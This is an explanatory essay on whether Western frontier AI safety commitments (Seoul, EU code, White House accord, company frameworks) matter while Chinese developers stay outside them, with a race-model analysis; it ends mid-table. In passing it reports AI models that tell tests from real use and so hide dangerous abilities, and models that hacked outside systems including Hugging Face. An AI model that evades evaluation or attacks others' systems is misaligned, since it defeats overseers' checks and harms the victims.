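# Do Western AI developers' safety commitments matter if Chinese developers stay outside them?

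## What have Western AI developers committed to, and who stands outside?

In AI safety commitments, the companies that build the most capable AI models promise to test them for dangerous abilities, withhold any they cannot make safe, and guard them against theft. Companies in the United States and Europe have made such promises since 2023, some in agreements with governments and some in their own policies. Most of the leading Chinese developers have not signed the same agreements. Critics conclude that a Western company that restrains itself only helps an unrestrained Chinese company get ahead. Defenders answer that much of the danger comes from a company's own models, regardless of who else is building them.

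### Basic terms

The commitments concern general-purpose AI, which *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines as models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. (More than 100 experts guided the report, and China was among the countries that nominated members of its advisory panel.) A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest level of capability so far. A model that was at the frontier a year ago may be ordinary now. The capability gap is how far Chinese models trail the best American ones, usually stated in months.

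Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has them can run the model on their own machines and alter it, for instance by training it not to refuse requests. Most American frontier developers keep their weights secret and sell access over the internet. Many of the best Chinese models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download their weights. Developers cannot recall published weights, and scientists consider open-weight models particularly easy to manipulate into ignoring their restrictions, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*.

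Compute, the computing power used to train, run and experiment with models, is expensive. Bengio and colleagues note that developers have announced data-centre investments worth hundreds of billions of dollars, and that part of the recent progress came from letting models use more compute while they work out an answer. A shortage of advanced chips therefore limits a developer after training as well as during it.

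Misuse means people using a model to do harm. Bengio and colleagues report, citing AI companies' own security analyses, that criminals and state-linked groups already use AI tools to assist in cyberattacks. Misalignment means a model pursuing aims or using methods that its developers and users did not intend, and it can happen without anyone intending harm. In September 2026 the New York Times reported that models built by OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had begun hacking outside systems, months after executives dismissed internal safety warnings. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises the episode.

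A safety framework is a published document in which a developer states which risks it tests for, at what thresholds it acts and what it then does. Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, published its first in September 2023. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated a framework in 2025.

### The Seoul commitments

The widest agreement dates from 21 May 2024, the opening day of an AI summit in Seoul, when the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) describes the companies' spread across countries as a world first. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025.

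The full text, archived in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), has eight numbered paragraphs, and the first four describe a procedure. A company assesses the risks of a frontier model before deploying it and, "as appropriate", before and during training. It sets thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, and gives specific examples of what would cross them. It explains which mitigations will keep the risk below those thresholds, and continues developing or deploying the model only if it judges that the remaining risk is below them. If no mitigation is sufficient, the signatories promise "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

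Suppose a company's threshold is a model that would give a novice serious help in making a biological weapon, and tests suggest that a new model can do this. The company trains the model to refuse such requests, adds a filter that blocks dangerous answers, and tests again. If determined testers can still get dangerous answers, the company must keep working on the safeguards, and if it runs out of safeguards to try, it must shelve the model.

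Each company sets its own threshold, with input from "trusted actors", including its home government, as appropriate. It also decides whether its model has crossed that threshold, so two signatories can look at the same evidence and reach opposite decisions without either breaking its commitments. The tests have also become less dependable. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous ability could go undetected before release.

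To protect "proprietary and unreleased model weights", signatories promise to invest in cybersecurity and in safeguards against insider threats. This wording leaves a company free to publish its weights. Two of the original signatories spoke about open models on the day they signed: Meta's president of global affairs pointed to Llama 3, then the company's latest open model, and the head of the Technology Innovation Institute, a research body in the United Arab Emirates, said the institute was committed to releasing its language models openly.

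The transparency promises have a wide exception. Companies will report publicly on how they carry out the commitments, except where doing so would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the public benefit. They should instead share those details with trusted actors, including their home governments, which the signatories define by where a company has its headquarters. That means the Chinese government for a Chinese signatory and the US government for most of the others. The commitments don't require any company to give a rival country's government more than it publishes, so a signatory on one side has little means of checking on a signatory on the other.

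The commitments are voluntary, and no inspector or penalty enforces them. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, welcomed them in the British government's announcement but said that a voluntary commitment "will obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures". Signatories may also change their approach as the science develops, provided they explain the changes in public. METR's *Published company policies*, a collection kept by an American nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, contains nine versions of Anthropic's framework, from the first in September 2023 to version 3.4 in 2026. Under the Seoul commitments, the company alone decides whether a revision tightens or loosens its promises.

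### Who signed, and who followed through

Zhipu, a Beijing developer of large language models, was the only Chinese company among the first 16. Its chief executive, Peng Zhang, said at the time that advanced AI brought "the crucial responsibility of ensuring AI safety". The British government added more organisations to the list on 7 February 2025, according to its page for the agreement, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). MLex (2025), a news service on regulation, named them as the American companies Nvidia and Magic and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI. That makes three Chinese companies out of 20.

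By December 2025, some developers that had signed a commitment to publish a safety framework had not done so. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* tracks which signatories have published one.

| Home of the signatory | Had published a safety framework | Had not |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | IBM (a summary of existing practices only), Inflection AI |
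| Canada | Cohere | |
| France | | Mistral AI |
| South Korea | Naver | Samsung (a framework for AI on devices only) |
| United Arab Emirates | G42 | Technology Innovation Institute |
| China | | 01.AI, MiniMax, Zhipu |

Almost a year after the deadline, all three Chinese signatories were in the right-hand column, as was Mistral, the only signatory based in the European Union. The American companies at the frontier had all published something, though METR says that including a document in its index does not mean it endorses the contents.

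Chinese developers are only partly outside the Seoul commitments. Three signed, but none of them had published a framework by the end of 2025. DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (which makes the Kimi models) and Alibaba (which makes the Qwen models), which are among the best-known Chinese developers, did not sign, although Alibaba has invested in two of the signatories, Zhipu and MiniMax. In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed a separate set of domestic commitments.

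The Seoul signatories' promises apply only to frontier AI, which the end of the text defines as models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". Read strictly, this definition excludes every model from a developer a few months behind the leaders. Such a developer could sign in good faith and still have promised almost nothing until it caught up.

Governments divided along similar lines. On the last day of the Seoul summit, 27 countries and the EU agreed to work towards shared risk thresholds for frontier AI, but China was not among them, according to the law firm Freshfields. Company signatories, including China's Zhipu, said their thresholds should align with international agreements their home governments have joined, but China had stayed out of the only Seoul agreement meant to produce common thresholds.

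### The EU code and the White House accord

The EU's AI Act places binding duties on providers of general-purpose models, with extra duties for the few whose models are advanced enough to pose what the law calls systemic risk. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) offers a voluntary way to meet these duties. Independent experts drafted the code, which has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. A provider that signs can show that it obeys the law by following the code, with less paperwork than proving compliance another way would require.

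No Chinese developer had signed the EU code of practice by September 2026. The Commission's list at that date had 21 full signatories. The larger ones were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, ServiceNow and Writer; the rest were AI Studio Delta, Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, Linagora, Open Hippo and Pleias. xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta, one of the largest American developers, was also absent. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that Meta had declined to sign in the summer of 2025.

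Chinese developers also stayed out of a second EU code, on labelling AI-generated content. About 190 organisations had signed it by August 2026. *欧盟的“有条件需要”* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, names only one Chinese company among them, the computer maker Lenovo. It also describes European companies moving work to Chinese open-weight models to save money and avoid depending on American suppliers. Siemens, for example, is building one of these models, Qwen, into its software for managing products.

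A Chinese provider that offers a model in the EU has to comply with the AI Act whether or not it signs the EU's code. Euronews' *Unlike the EU, Trump's new AI pact lets tech companies police themselves* (2026) puts the maximum fine for breaking the rules at 3% of global turnover. Signatories can withdraw from the code at any time, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, but the Act still applies to them. The Seoul commitments have no such legal backing.

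The newest American promise has no such backing. On 29 September 2026 six companies, all American, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. President Trump described the one-page document as "morally binding". Basu reports that the companies agreed to "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by their boards. The accord is voluntary, as *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) also notes, and it mentions future "laws or regulations" only vaguely. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed it and told reporters that it was only "a start".

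### Three kinds of commitment

Companies tend to put different kinds of promises into one document. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares 12 company frameworks and finds shared components including capability thresholds, protection of model weights and deployment safeguards. A competitor's absence from such commitments affects them differently.

Safety measures are the testing, alignment work and safeguards that a developer applies to its own models. Alignment work is the effort to make a model pursue the aims its developers intend. Bengio and colleagues write that in 2025, for example, several companies released new models with additional safeguards after they could not rule out through testing that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

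Holding back means not training or releasing a model, or doing so later, because its risks are too high. One example is the Seoul promise not to develop or deploy a model whose risks stay above the threshold. The companies in 2025 would also have been holding back if they had kept their models off the market until they could rule out the danger. The term also covers pacing, in which developers deliberately improve capabilities more slowly than they could.

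Security measures protect model weights and research secrets from theft and copying. For example, the Seoul signatories promised to guard unreleased weights against hackers and disloyal employees. But a developer can also copy a model's abilities cheaply through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Ordinary paid access may be enough for this, without a break-in.

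In practice, one kind of commitment can turn into another. A safety test that goes badly leads to a delay, and a company that cannot secure a model's weights may decide not to train it yet. But the objection about China needs a separate answer for each kind, because each has different benefits and drawbacks. When a company adds safeguards to a model, it can still sell the model and has one less dangerous product to answer for, although a would-be attacker may turn to a rival's unguarded one. When it withholds the model, it gives up revenue and perhaps some of its lead, and the public may benefit only until somebody else releases an equivalent. The objection is strongest against withholding models. It is weakest against security measures, because a competitor that has promised nothing is one of the parties a company most wants to keep away from its weights, and that competitor's refusal to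 sign is a reason to guard them more closely.

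## Why do some say that Western restraint only helps China?

The argument that Western restraint only helps China has four premises, and its conclusion needs all of them.

1. Restraint costs speed. A company that spends staff and compute on precautions, or waits before training or releasing a model, improves its models more slowly than it could.
2. Chinese developers will not match it. Nobody could force them to, and the rewards for carrying on are too large.
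3. The lost speed lets them take the lead.
4. A Chinese lead is worse than the risk that the restraint avoids.

The fourth premise is stronger than it first looks, because restraint may not avoid the risk. Suppose a model is dangerous because nobody knows how to control it. If an American company shelves it and a Chinese company builds an equivalent some months later, the world faces the same danger and the Americans have also lost their lead. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that projects tied to the Chinese Communist Party "will run the alignment risks that US companies are carefully preventing".

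### Who makes the argument

The plainest defence of the second premise came eight months earlier, in Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). He argued that stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, was "fundamentally untenable". If every company in the democracies slowed down, whether by agreement or by law, "authoritarian countries would simply keep going". He wrote that AI has too much economic and military value, and that there is no meaningful way to enforce a halt. He based this forecast about diplomacy on reasoning from incentives, which he warns against in the same essay when pessimists use it to predict that AI will inevitably seek power. By September he was proposing a slowdown himself, though one small enough to preserve the American lead.

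President Trump holds the broadest version of this view. On 13 September 2026, just after the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had called for slower AI development, he told reporters that the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins with AI wins" (Stanciuc, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*, 2026). He acknowledged that guardrails were possible. The next day he posted that the idea of AI destroying humanity was a hoax, and that only China was happy about a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres (ABC News, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, 2026).

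Trump's argument depends on his denial of the risk. If the danger is imaginary, slowing down has no benefit to weigh against a Chinese lead. But OpenAI's models had attacked another AI company, Hugging Face, that July, which counts against his denial. Two weeks after the "hoax" posts, he praised the White House accord as "morally binding", so he seems to object more to slowing down than to safety promises.

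House Speaker Mike Johnson made a narrower claim. *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question* (Murphy, 2026) reports that he said on CNN that "China will overlap us" if the government began to regulate AI. Two days later he ruled out a moratorium because the country would "lose our edge to China", but he also said of the AI companies, "If they want to slow it down, they should" (Reuters, *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge*, 2026). David Sacks, who chairs the president's council of science advisers, took the same position. He told the companies to go ahead and slow down, but to stop asking for an approval regime or an exemption from antitrust law. The Washington Free Beacon's editorial *Hey Dario* (2026) quotes him with approval.

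Johnson and Sacks, two prominent supporters of the argument, object to anything that slows all the American companies together, but not to a company restraining itself. The argument supports this distinction, because the country keeps its lead if one company slows down and its American rivals carry on, but not if they all slow down. Most of the Seoul commitments amount to voluntary promises that a single company makes and keeps, so Johnson and Sacks's objection doesn't apply to them.

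Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has put the fourth premise most starkly. In June 2026 he called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*, 2026). In September he told an event held by the right-wing news site Breitbart that "there is no day after tomorrow" if China wins, and that "nothing else would matter" if China pulled away (ChinaTechNews.com, *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*, 2026).

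By October, Bessent was also saying that AI companies must own their risks and that the United States would propose a joint system with China for warning of AI incidents, according to Stan (2026), in *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership*. Such a system is useful only if some AI accidents would threaten both countries, whoever is ahead. The proposal is therefore hard to reconcile with the view that only the lead matters.

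The Free Beacon's editors went further than any of these politicians and opposed slowing down even in step with China. They wrote that a global slowdown would give up America's lead, but did not explain how. If both countries slowed in proportion, the United States would stay ahead. It would lose its lead if China cheated, or if the agreement set a fixed ceiling that China could catch up to, but those are objections to particular agreements.

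Some Chinese commentators hold the second premise in reverse. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, said of the American companies that "they all want others to slow down while they keep running". Qi (2026) quotes the remark in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Some people on each side therefore assume that the other would never slow down. This is good evidence of distrust, but weaker evidence of what either government would do if it could check on the other.

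### Military, commercial and political versions

People who agree that a Chinese lead would be bad disagree about what China would gain from it, and they recommend different things.

The military version of this argument is that better models lead to better weapons and better hacking. Amodei writes in his September essay that Chinese projects could "militarily dominate democracies", for instance with AI-driven drones. Johnson's appeal to the national security of "every American family" is another example of this argument.

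The commercial version of the argument is about whose models the world uses. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, an article on the British site UnHerd, says a country can win by owning the open-weight model that everyone else builds on or by being first to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He thinks a slowdown threatens both. He writes that users downloaded the Chinese model Qwen three billion times in six months and that developing countries are rapidly adopting Chinese AI. If the United States required every model to have inspectors, tests before release and an owner who can recall it, American open-weight competitors could not comply, because nobody can recall their weights. Bessent also told Congress on 15 September that the United States needs more open-source AI to compete, according to Revell (2026) in *Bessent says US needs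 more open-source AI models to compete with China*.

In this version of the argument, restraint can hurt even while American models remain the most capable, because many customers will settle for a Chinese model that is free, nearly as good and easy to adapt. It also implies that delaying the most advanced models by a few months matters less than refusing to publish weights.

The political version of the argument is that a Chinese lead in AI would threaten freedom. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, argues that the political systems in which the most advanced AI is built will shape the rules for its use. Authoritarian governments have always depended on people to carry out surveillance and repression, and they can recruit and trust only so many. AI could remove that limit. The paper points to Xinjiang, where Chinese security agencies already use facial recognition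 and biometric data against ethnic minorities.

This is a serious worry, but an American lead would do less to prevent it than the paper suggests, because a government can automate surveillance at home with models some way behind the frontier. Anthropic partly concedes this when it warns that China could gain the advantage with near-frontier models by putting them to use faster.

The commercial and military versions of this argument also conflict. An American company should publish its models' weights if the goal is to win over developers worldwide, but guard them if the goal is to keep a military edge, because the Chinese military can download published weights as easily as anyone else.

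### The race model

The theory behind this argument predates the rivalry over chatbots. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman built a small mathematical model of several teams racing to create the first transformative AI.

- There are *n* teams.
- Each team has a capability *c*, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and a maximum called µ (mu).
- Each team chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
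- A team's score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins the race. Precautions therefore cost speed, one for one.
- Enmity, *e*, measures how much a team minds a rival's success. At 0 it doesn't care who wins. At 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Only the winner's safety level, *s*, affects what happens next. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − *e* if a rival's does, and 0 if there is a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own safety level.

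When all teams know each other's capabilities, the most capable team always wins. Its safety level equals its lead over the second most capable team divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

Suppose the leader has a capability of 1.5, the follower has 1.2, and enmity is 1. The leader wants to be careful and tries a safety level of 0.5, which gives it a score of 1.0. The follower can beat that by cutting its own safety to just under 0.2. It then has only about a 20% chance of avoiding disaster, but at full enmity losing is worth nothing to it, so it takes the risk. The leader has to cut its safety to 0.3, which raises its score to 1.2. The follower could match that only by dropping every precaution and guaranteeing a disaster, so the race settles there, with a 70% chance of disaster.

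If enmity falls by half, to 0.5, the follower gains something from a rival's success and has less reason to gamble. The leader can then choose a safety level of 0.6, which lowers the chance of disaster to 40%. Doubling the lead to 0.6 while leaving enmity at 1 has the same effect.

Those figures are for one pair of teams. Armstrong and colleagues also give formulas for the average risk when chance sets the capabilities. With µ at 2, so that skill can make twice as much difference to the score as precautions can, the formulas yield these chances of disaster:

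| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability, even its own | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More enmity between teams never makes the race safer. Adding teams usually makes it more dangerous. The one exception is when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. Extra teams can then lower the risk, because only weak teams skimp on safety and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals.

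Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that teams in their model are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability. A team that can see a rival close behind has a reason to drop precautions, while a team without that information can only act on the average case. Knowing everyone's capability is usually more dangerous than knowing only one's own, though it can be safer when enmity is low and skill counts for little. AI companies can see most of each other's capability, since they publish their models' scores and outsiders test the models as soon as they appear. But hiding the scores could make agreements harder to reach, because rivals need to trust each other and, as Armstrong and colleagues note, secrecy gets in the way of building trust.

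The model supports part of the argument against restraint. A careful leader with a determined rival is under pressure to cut corners, and may lose to someone more reckless if it ignores that pressure. Anthropic's paper similarly argues that if Chinese labs are level or close behind, companies will feel pushed to release models without prudent testing, and governments will hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind.

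But the model doesn't support abandoning precautions. In the example, the leader's best choice is a safety level of 0.3. Dropping to 0 would still win the race but would guarantee a disaster. In this model, a leader should take as many precautions as its lead allows, but no more.

Bessent's remark that "nothing else would matter" after a Chinese victory would put enmity at 1 or above, meaning that a team sees losing as at least as bad as disaster. For a given lead, that makes the race as dangerous as the model allows, because the model gives every team the same enmity, and a team that is behind will then take almost any risk to win. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity directly by building trust between nations, sharing discoveries or merging projects.

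The model assumes some of what the argument needs to prove. Its scoring rule includes the argument's first premise, that safety slows development. It has a single finish line, whereas Anthropic's paper rejects the word "race" because it suggests that one side will conclusively win. The model also assumes that only the winner's AI can do harm, but an AI system can cause a disaster even if its developer is behind, or before its developer has released it.

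### Which commitments the argument reaches

The four premises don't apply equally to the three kinds of commitment.

| Premise | Safety measures | Holding back | Security measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restraint costs speed | Sometimes | Yes, by definition | A little, through friction for the company's own staff |
| Chinese developers won't match it | Matters for misuse, much less for a company's own misaligned model | Matters a great deal | A reason to do more |
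| Lost speed gives them the lead | Only if the delays add up to more than the lead | Depends on the length of the delay | Mostly reversed: theft is what would give them the lead |
| A Chinese lead is worse than the risk | Relevant only if the lead is really at stake | The central question | A reason to do more |

The first premise is the argument's weak point when it is applied to safety measures. Some tests and safeguards do delay a release and use compute that could have gone into improving the model, but others make the product more attractive to buyers. Sacks, who opposes the slowdown, argues in the post quoted by the Free Beacon that unpredictable models already do worse in the market, and that since the Hugging Face attack both companies have had a commercial reason to accept a somewhat weaker model if customers can rely on it. If he is right, much alignment work doesn't set a company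 back in the race, and a Chinese competitor that skips it has a worse product.

Whether the second premise is true depends on where the harm comes from. A rival's weak safeguards matter for misuse, since an attacker can switch models. But if a company's own model starts breaking into other people's systems, the victims are harmed regardless of what Chinese developers have committed to.

Holding back is the kind of restraint for which all four premises can be true at once, but whether they are true still depends on how much a developer holds back. A two-week delay to finish a test and a two-year halt both count, but only the halt could plausibly change who leads. Trump and Leavy treat any slowdown as if it handed over first place. This skips the third premise, which holds only if the delay is longer than the lead.

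Concern about helping China is a reason for stronger commitments on security. Bessent told Congress that Chinese firms distil American closed models. Anyone who believes that, and that a Chinese lead would be a catastrophe, should want American companies to promise more security than they do now. Bessent's preference for more open-source American models is harder to reconcile with this, since a company that publishes its weights can no longer protect them.

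### What is an AI lead worth?

Everything so far has assumed that a Chinese lead would be a disaster on the scale of the risks that restraint is meant to avoid. Stefan Bauschard, who writes a newsletter on education and AI, thinks nobody has shown this. In *The Race to What?* (2026), he calls Amodei's claim of grave danger "more asserted than demonstrated". He accepts that the United States can't halt AI development while China continues, and that democracies need capable drones and cyber defences. But he objects that the argument leaves out the steps between having a better model and dominating the world.

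He asks what the lead would be in, how large it would be and how long it would last. One country may have the model that solves the hardest mathematics problem while the other uses AI in more of its factories. An American company may release the best model in September, and a Chinese company may release a better one in October. Even with a model that scores high on benchmarks, a country that wants drones still has to source the minerals, make the parts, power the factory, train the engineers and move the finished machines to where the fighting is. He argues that a lead would matter only if it were a specific gap that changed what one side could do to the other, such as a hacking system whose attacks the other side could neither detect nor recover from.

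He also sees a contradiction in Amodei's fearing that advanced AI will escape human control while expecting China's AI to obey the Chinese state. This part of the objection is weaker, because Amodei presents these as alternative disasters. Chinese developers might lose control of their AI, or they might keep control and gain the power that comes with it, and a person can consistently worry about both.

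Anthropic's paper, published four months before Bauschard's article, contains the best answer to him because it describes a specific gap of the kind he asks for. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find software vulnerabilities and chain them into an attack without human help. Using it, the makers of Firefox fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese lab had built such a model first, the Chinese government would have had the first chance to use it against American infrastructure. Bauschard's point about factories matters little here because software needs no minerals or assembly lines. Anthropic expects that a government could deploy a new ability of this sort in weeks.

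The paper adds that a lead may reinforce itself, because better models speed up research in semiconductors, biotechnology and materials, and increasingly help to build the next models. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026), published by the research organisation Forethought, describes a similar mechanism but starts from compute. As AI improves, a country with more chips can run more AI researchers and more experiments, and can put more AI workers into its economy and, if necessary, its armed forces. On this account, the number of chips each side has is a better indicator of national power than a lead of a few months between models.

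Mythos shows that being first can matter, at least for hacking, but it is much weaker evidence of lasting domination. The American side had the model first, and Anthropic reports a burst of software repairs. Such a head start loses value as the other side patches its software or builds its own version. Anthropic also has an interest in the answer, since the paper uses the danger of a Chinese lead to argue for tighter controls on the chips and model outputs that Anthropic's Chinese competitors rely on.

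The claim that a lead compounds is stronger. If AI comes to do most AI research, a gap of a few months could grow until it decided a war, and Bauschard's list of mines, factories and supply lines would matter less. He replies that if AI becomes powerful enough to make all of those unimportant, we shouldn't assume the leading country will still control it. A lead that compounds faster is worth more, but it also makes it more important that the leader's own models follow instructions.

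Holding a large lead may also be dangerous. Bauschard cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, the research arm of *Foreign Policy* magazine, which warned that Beijing might move against Taiwan or sabotage American projects if it believed American companies were close to human-level AI. Anthropic, by contrast, expects China to be more willing to talk about safety when it is well behind. A government that is losing ground might do either, depending on whether it thinks the gap will last and what it expects the winner to do with its lead.

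## How has the Western debate over restraint changed since DeepSeek-R1?

The Western debate over restraint has changed direction twice since the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. Over the next thirteen months, American politicians talked more about beating China and less about safety, while OpenAI and Anthropic made their safety commitments depend more on what rivals did. DeepSeek's release strengthened this shift but didn't start it. In the summer of 2026, the heads of several American companies began asking for slower progress, and Anthropic on its own delayed a model, for reasons that had little to do with China.

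### What DeepSeek released

DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company that grew out of a hedge fund, released R1 on 20 January 2025. R1 is a reasoning model, which means it works through a problem in writing before it answers. DeepSeek built it from V3, a general-purpose model it had published a month earlier. The company trained the model on mathematics and programming problems with answers a computer can check, rewarding correct attempts. R1 did about as well as OpenAI's reasoning model o1 on mathematics and coding tests.

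OpenAI had kept o1's weights and training method secret. DeepSeek published R1's weights, let anyone use or alter them, and described its training method in a paper. It also charged $2.19 for a million tokens of output (tokens are the short pieces of text that models read and write), compared with $60 for o1.

The most widely repeated figure was $5.6 million, DeepSeek's estimate of the cost of training V3. It covered the rental price of the chips for the final training run and excluded earlier experiments, staff and data. Still, investors wondered whether good models needed so many expensive chips. On 27 January the chipmaker Nvidia lost 17% of its value, nearly $600 billion, the largest one-day loss any company had suffered. That day, President Trump called R1 a "wake-up call" for American industry.

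Amodei answered within days in an essay, *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He estimated that the cost of training a model of a given ability was falling about fourfold a year, so a model as good as the American ones of a year earlier should cost a quarter as much. He judged V3 somewhat weaker than those models and counted that as another factor of two, so a cost eight times lower would have been normal. He put the cost of Anthropic's own Claude 3.5 Sonnet at a few tens of millions of dollars. If it was $40 million, an eighth would be $5 million, close to DeepSeek's figure. He told ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, that people who had not been following the field "had missed many of the previous steps".

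R1 was better evidence about the capability gap than about cost. OpenAI had first shown a version of o1 in September 2024, so secrecy protected its method for about four months. This gave people reason to doubt that American companies could keep an idea to themselves for years.

Amodei wanted stricter controls on exports of advanced chips, but he did not conclude that American companies should drop their precautions. He expected the best models of 2026 or 2027 to need millions of chips, and thought that only the United States would have such models unless China could get that many chips too. Anthropic's statement on the Paris summit in February 2025 likewise listed both "the need for democracies to keep the lead" and the risks of AI as matters for the next summit.

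### From Paris to the AI Action Plan

Vice President JD Vance spoke at that summit on 11 February 2025, three weeks after R1's release. He said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". He warned European governments against heavy regulation, and warned everyone against cheap technology that authoritarian governments subsidise and export. He didn't name DeepSeek. The United States and Britain then refused to sign the summit's closing declaration, which China signed.

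The Trump administration set out its AI policy on 23 July 2025 in *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*. The title and opening pages present AI as a contest for global dominance, and most of the recommendations are about building faster, with fewer rules and more data centres. The plan also recommends American open-weight models, on the grounds that they could become global standards.

But the plan also recommended research into how models work and how to control them, government tests of frontier models for national security risks, and better protection of American AI companies against spying. The administration favoured some safety and security measures, but opposed anything that looked like restraint.

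### Clauses that depend on rivals

Over the same period, the three leading American developers added passages to their frameworks about what happens if rivals take fewer precautions, though these passages serve different purposes.

In April 2025, OpenAI explicitly allowed itself to relax its safety requirements. It added a clause to its Preparedness Framework, the document that sets its risk thresholds, saying "we may adjust our requirements" if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first rigorously confirm that the risks had changed. It would also announce the adjustment publicly, judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. The first version of the framework, from December 2023, had no such clause and allowed OpenAI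 to release only models that it rated "medium" risk or lower after safeguards, regardless of what other developers released.

Fortune (2025) reported that critics singled out the new line. How much it permits depends on the third condition, because being "more protective than the rival" requires little if the rival has no safeguards. The condition might be easy to meet for misuse, since attackers can switch models, but it would be much harder to meet for misalignment.

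Google DeepMind's wording has become milder. In version 2.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, dated 4 February 2025, the company wrote that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It dropped that condition from the corresponding passage in version 3.0 of September 2025 and in version 3.1, which it dates to 17 April 2026. What remains is the observation that adopting certain mitigations protects society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection". This does not call for Google to relax its own mitigations, but the company could cite it as a reason to do so.

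When it announced version 2.0, Google DeepMind (2025) applied this reasoning to security, which it called a "collective-action problem". This complicates the earlier point that a rival's absence from safety commitments is no reason to guard weights less closely. If two American companies have equally good models, a thief will target the one with weaker security, so one Western company's carelessness makes the other's security spending much less effective.

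Anthropic made the largest change. In the first versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate mitigations in place before reaching the next level of capability, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by GovAI, an AI policy research centre. Anthropic replaced that promise on 24 February 2026. The current version of the policy, 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026.

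Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) applies the argument about China to competitors in general. Anthropic reasons that the risk to society depends on all developers. If one pauses while others continue without strong mitigations, those with the weakest protections set the pace, and the one that paused loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that "this situation has not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for. It now separates what it will do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry.

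An appendix sets out when rivals' conduct obliges Anthropic to act:

- **Anthropic is in the lead.** It has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will. It then delays development and deployment until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes that it has a significant lead.
- **All close competitors have strong safety measures.** There is strong evidence that everyone with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument. Anthropic then delays until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.
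- **A competitor finds a better safeguard** that Anthropic could copy at similar cost. It then makes a significant effort to match the improvement, but does not promise to delay.

"Highly capable" is a high threshold. It roughly means models that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or that have probably helped double the pace of AI progress.

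The appendix makes no promise to delay in the case that the China argument is about, where a careless competitor is close behind Anthropic. One promise requires Anthropic to have a clear lead and the other requires all its rivals to be careful, so one such competitor in any country is enough to rule out both. Anthropic does say that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances, but that is much weaker than a promise to pause.

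| | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of the wording | April 2025 | 17 April 2026 (version 3.1) | 8 July 2026 (version 3.4) |
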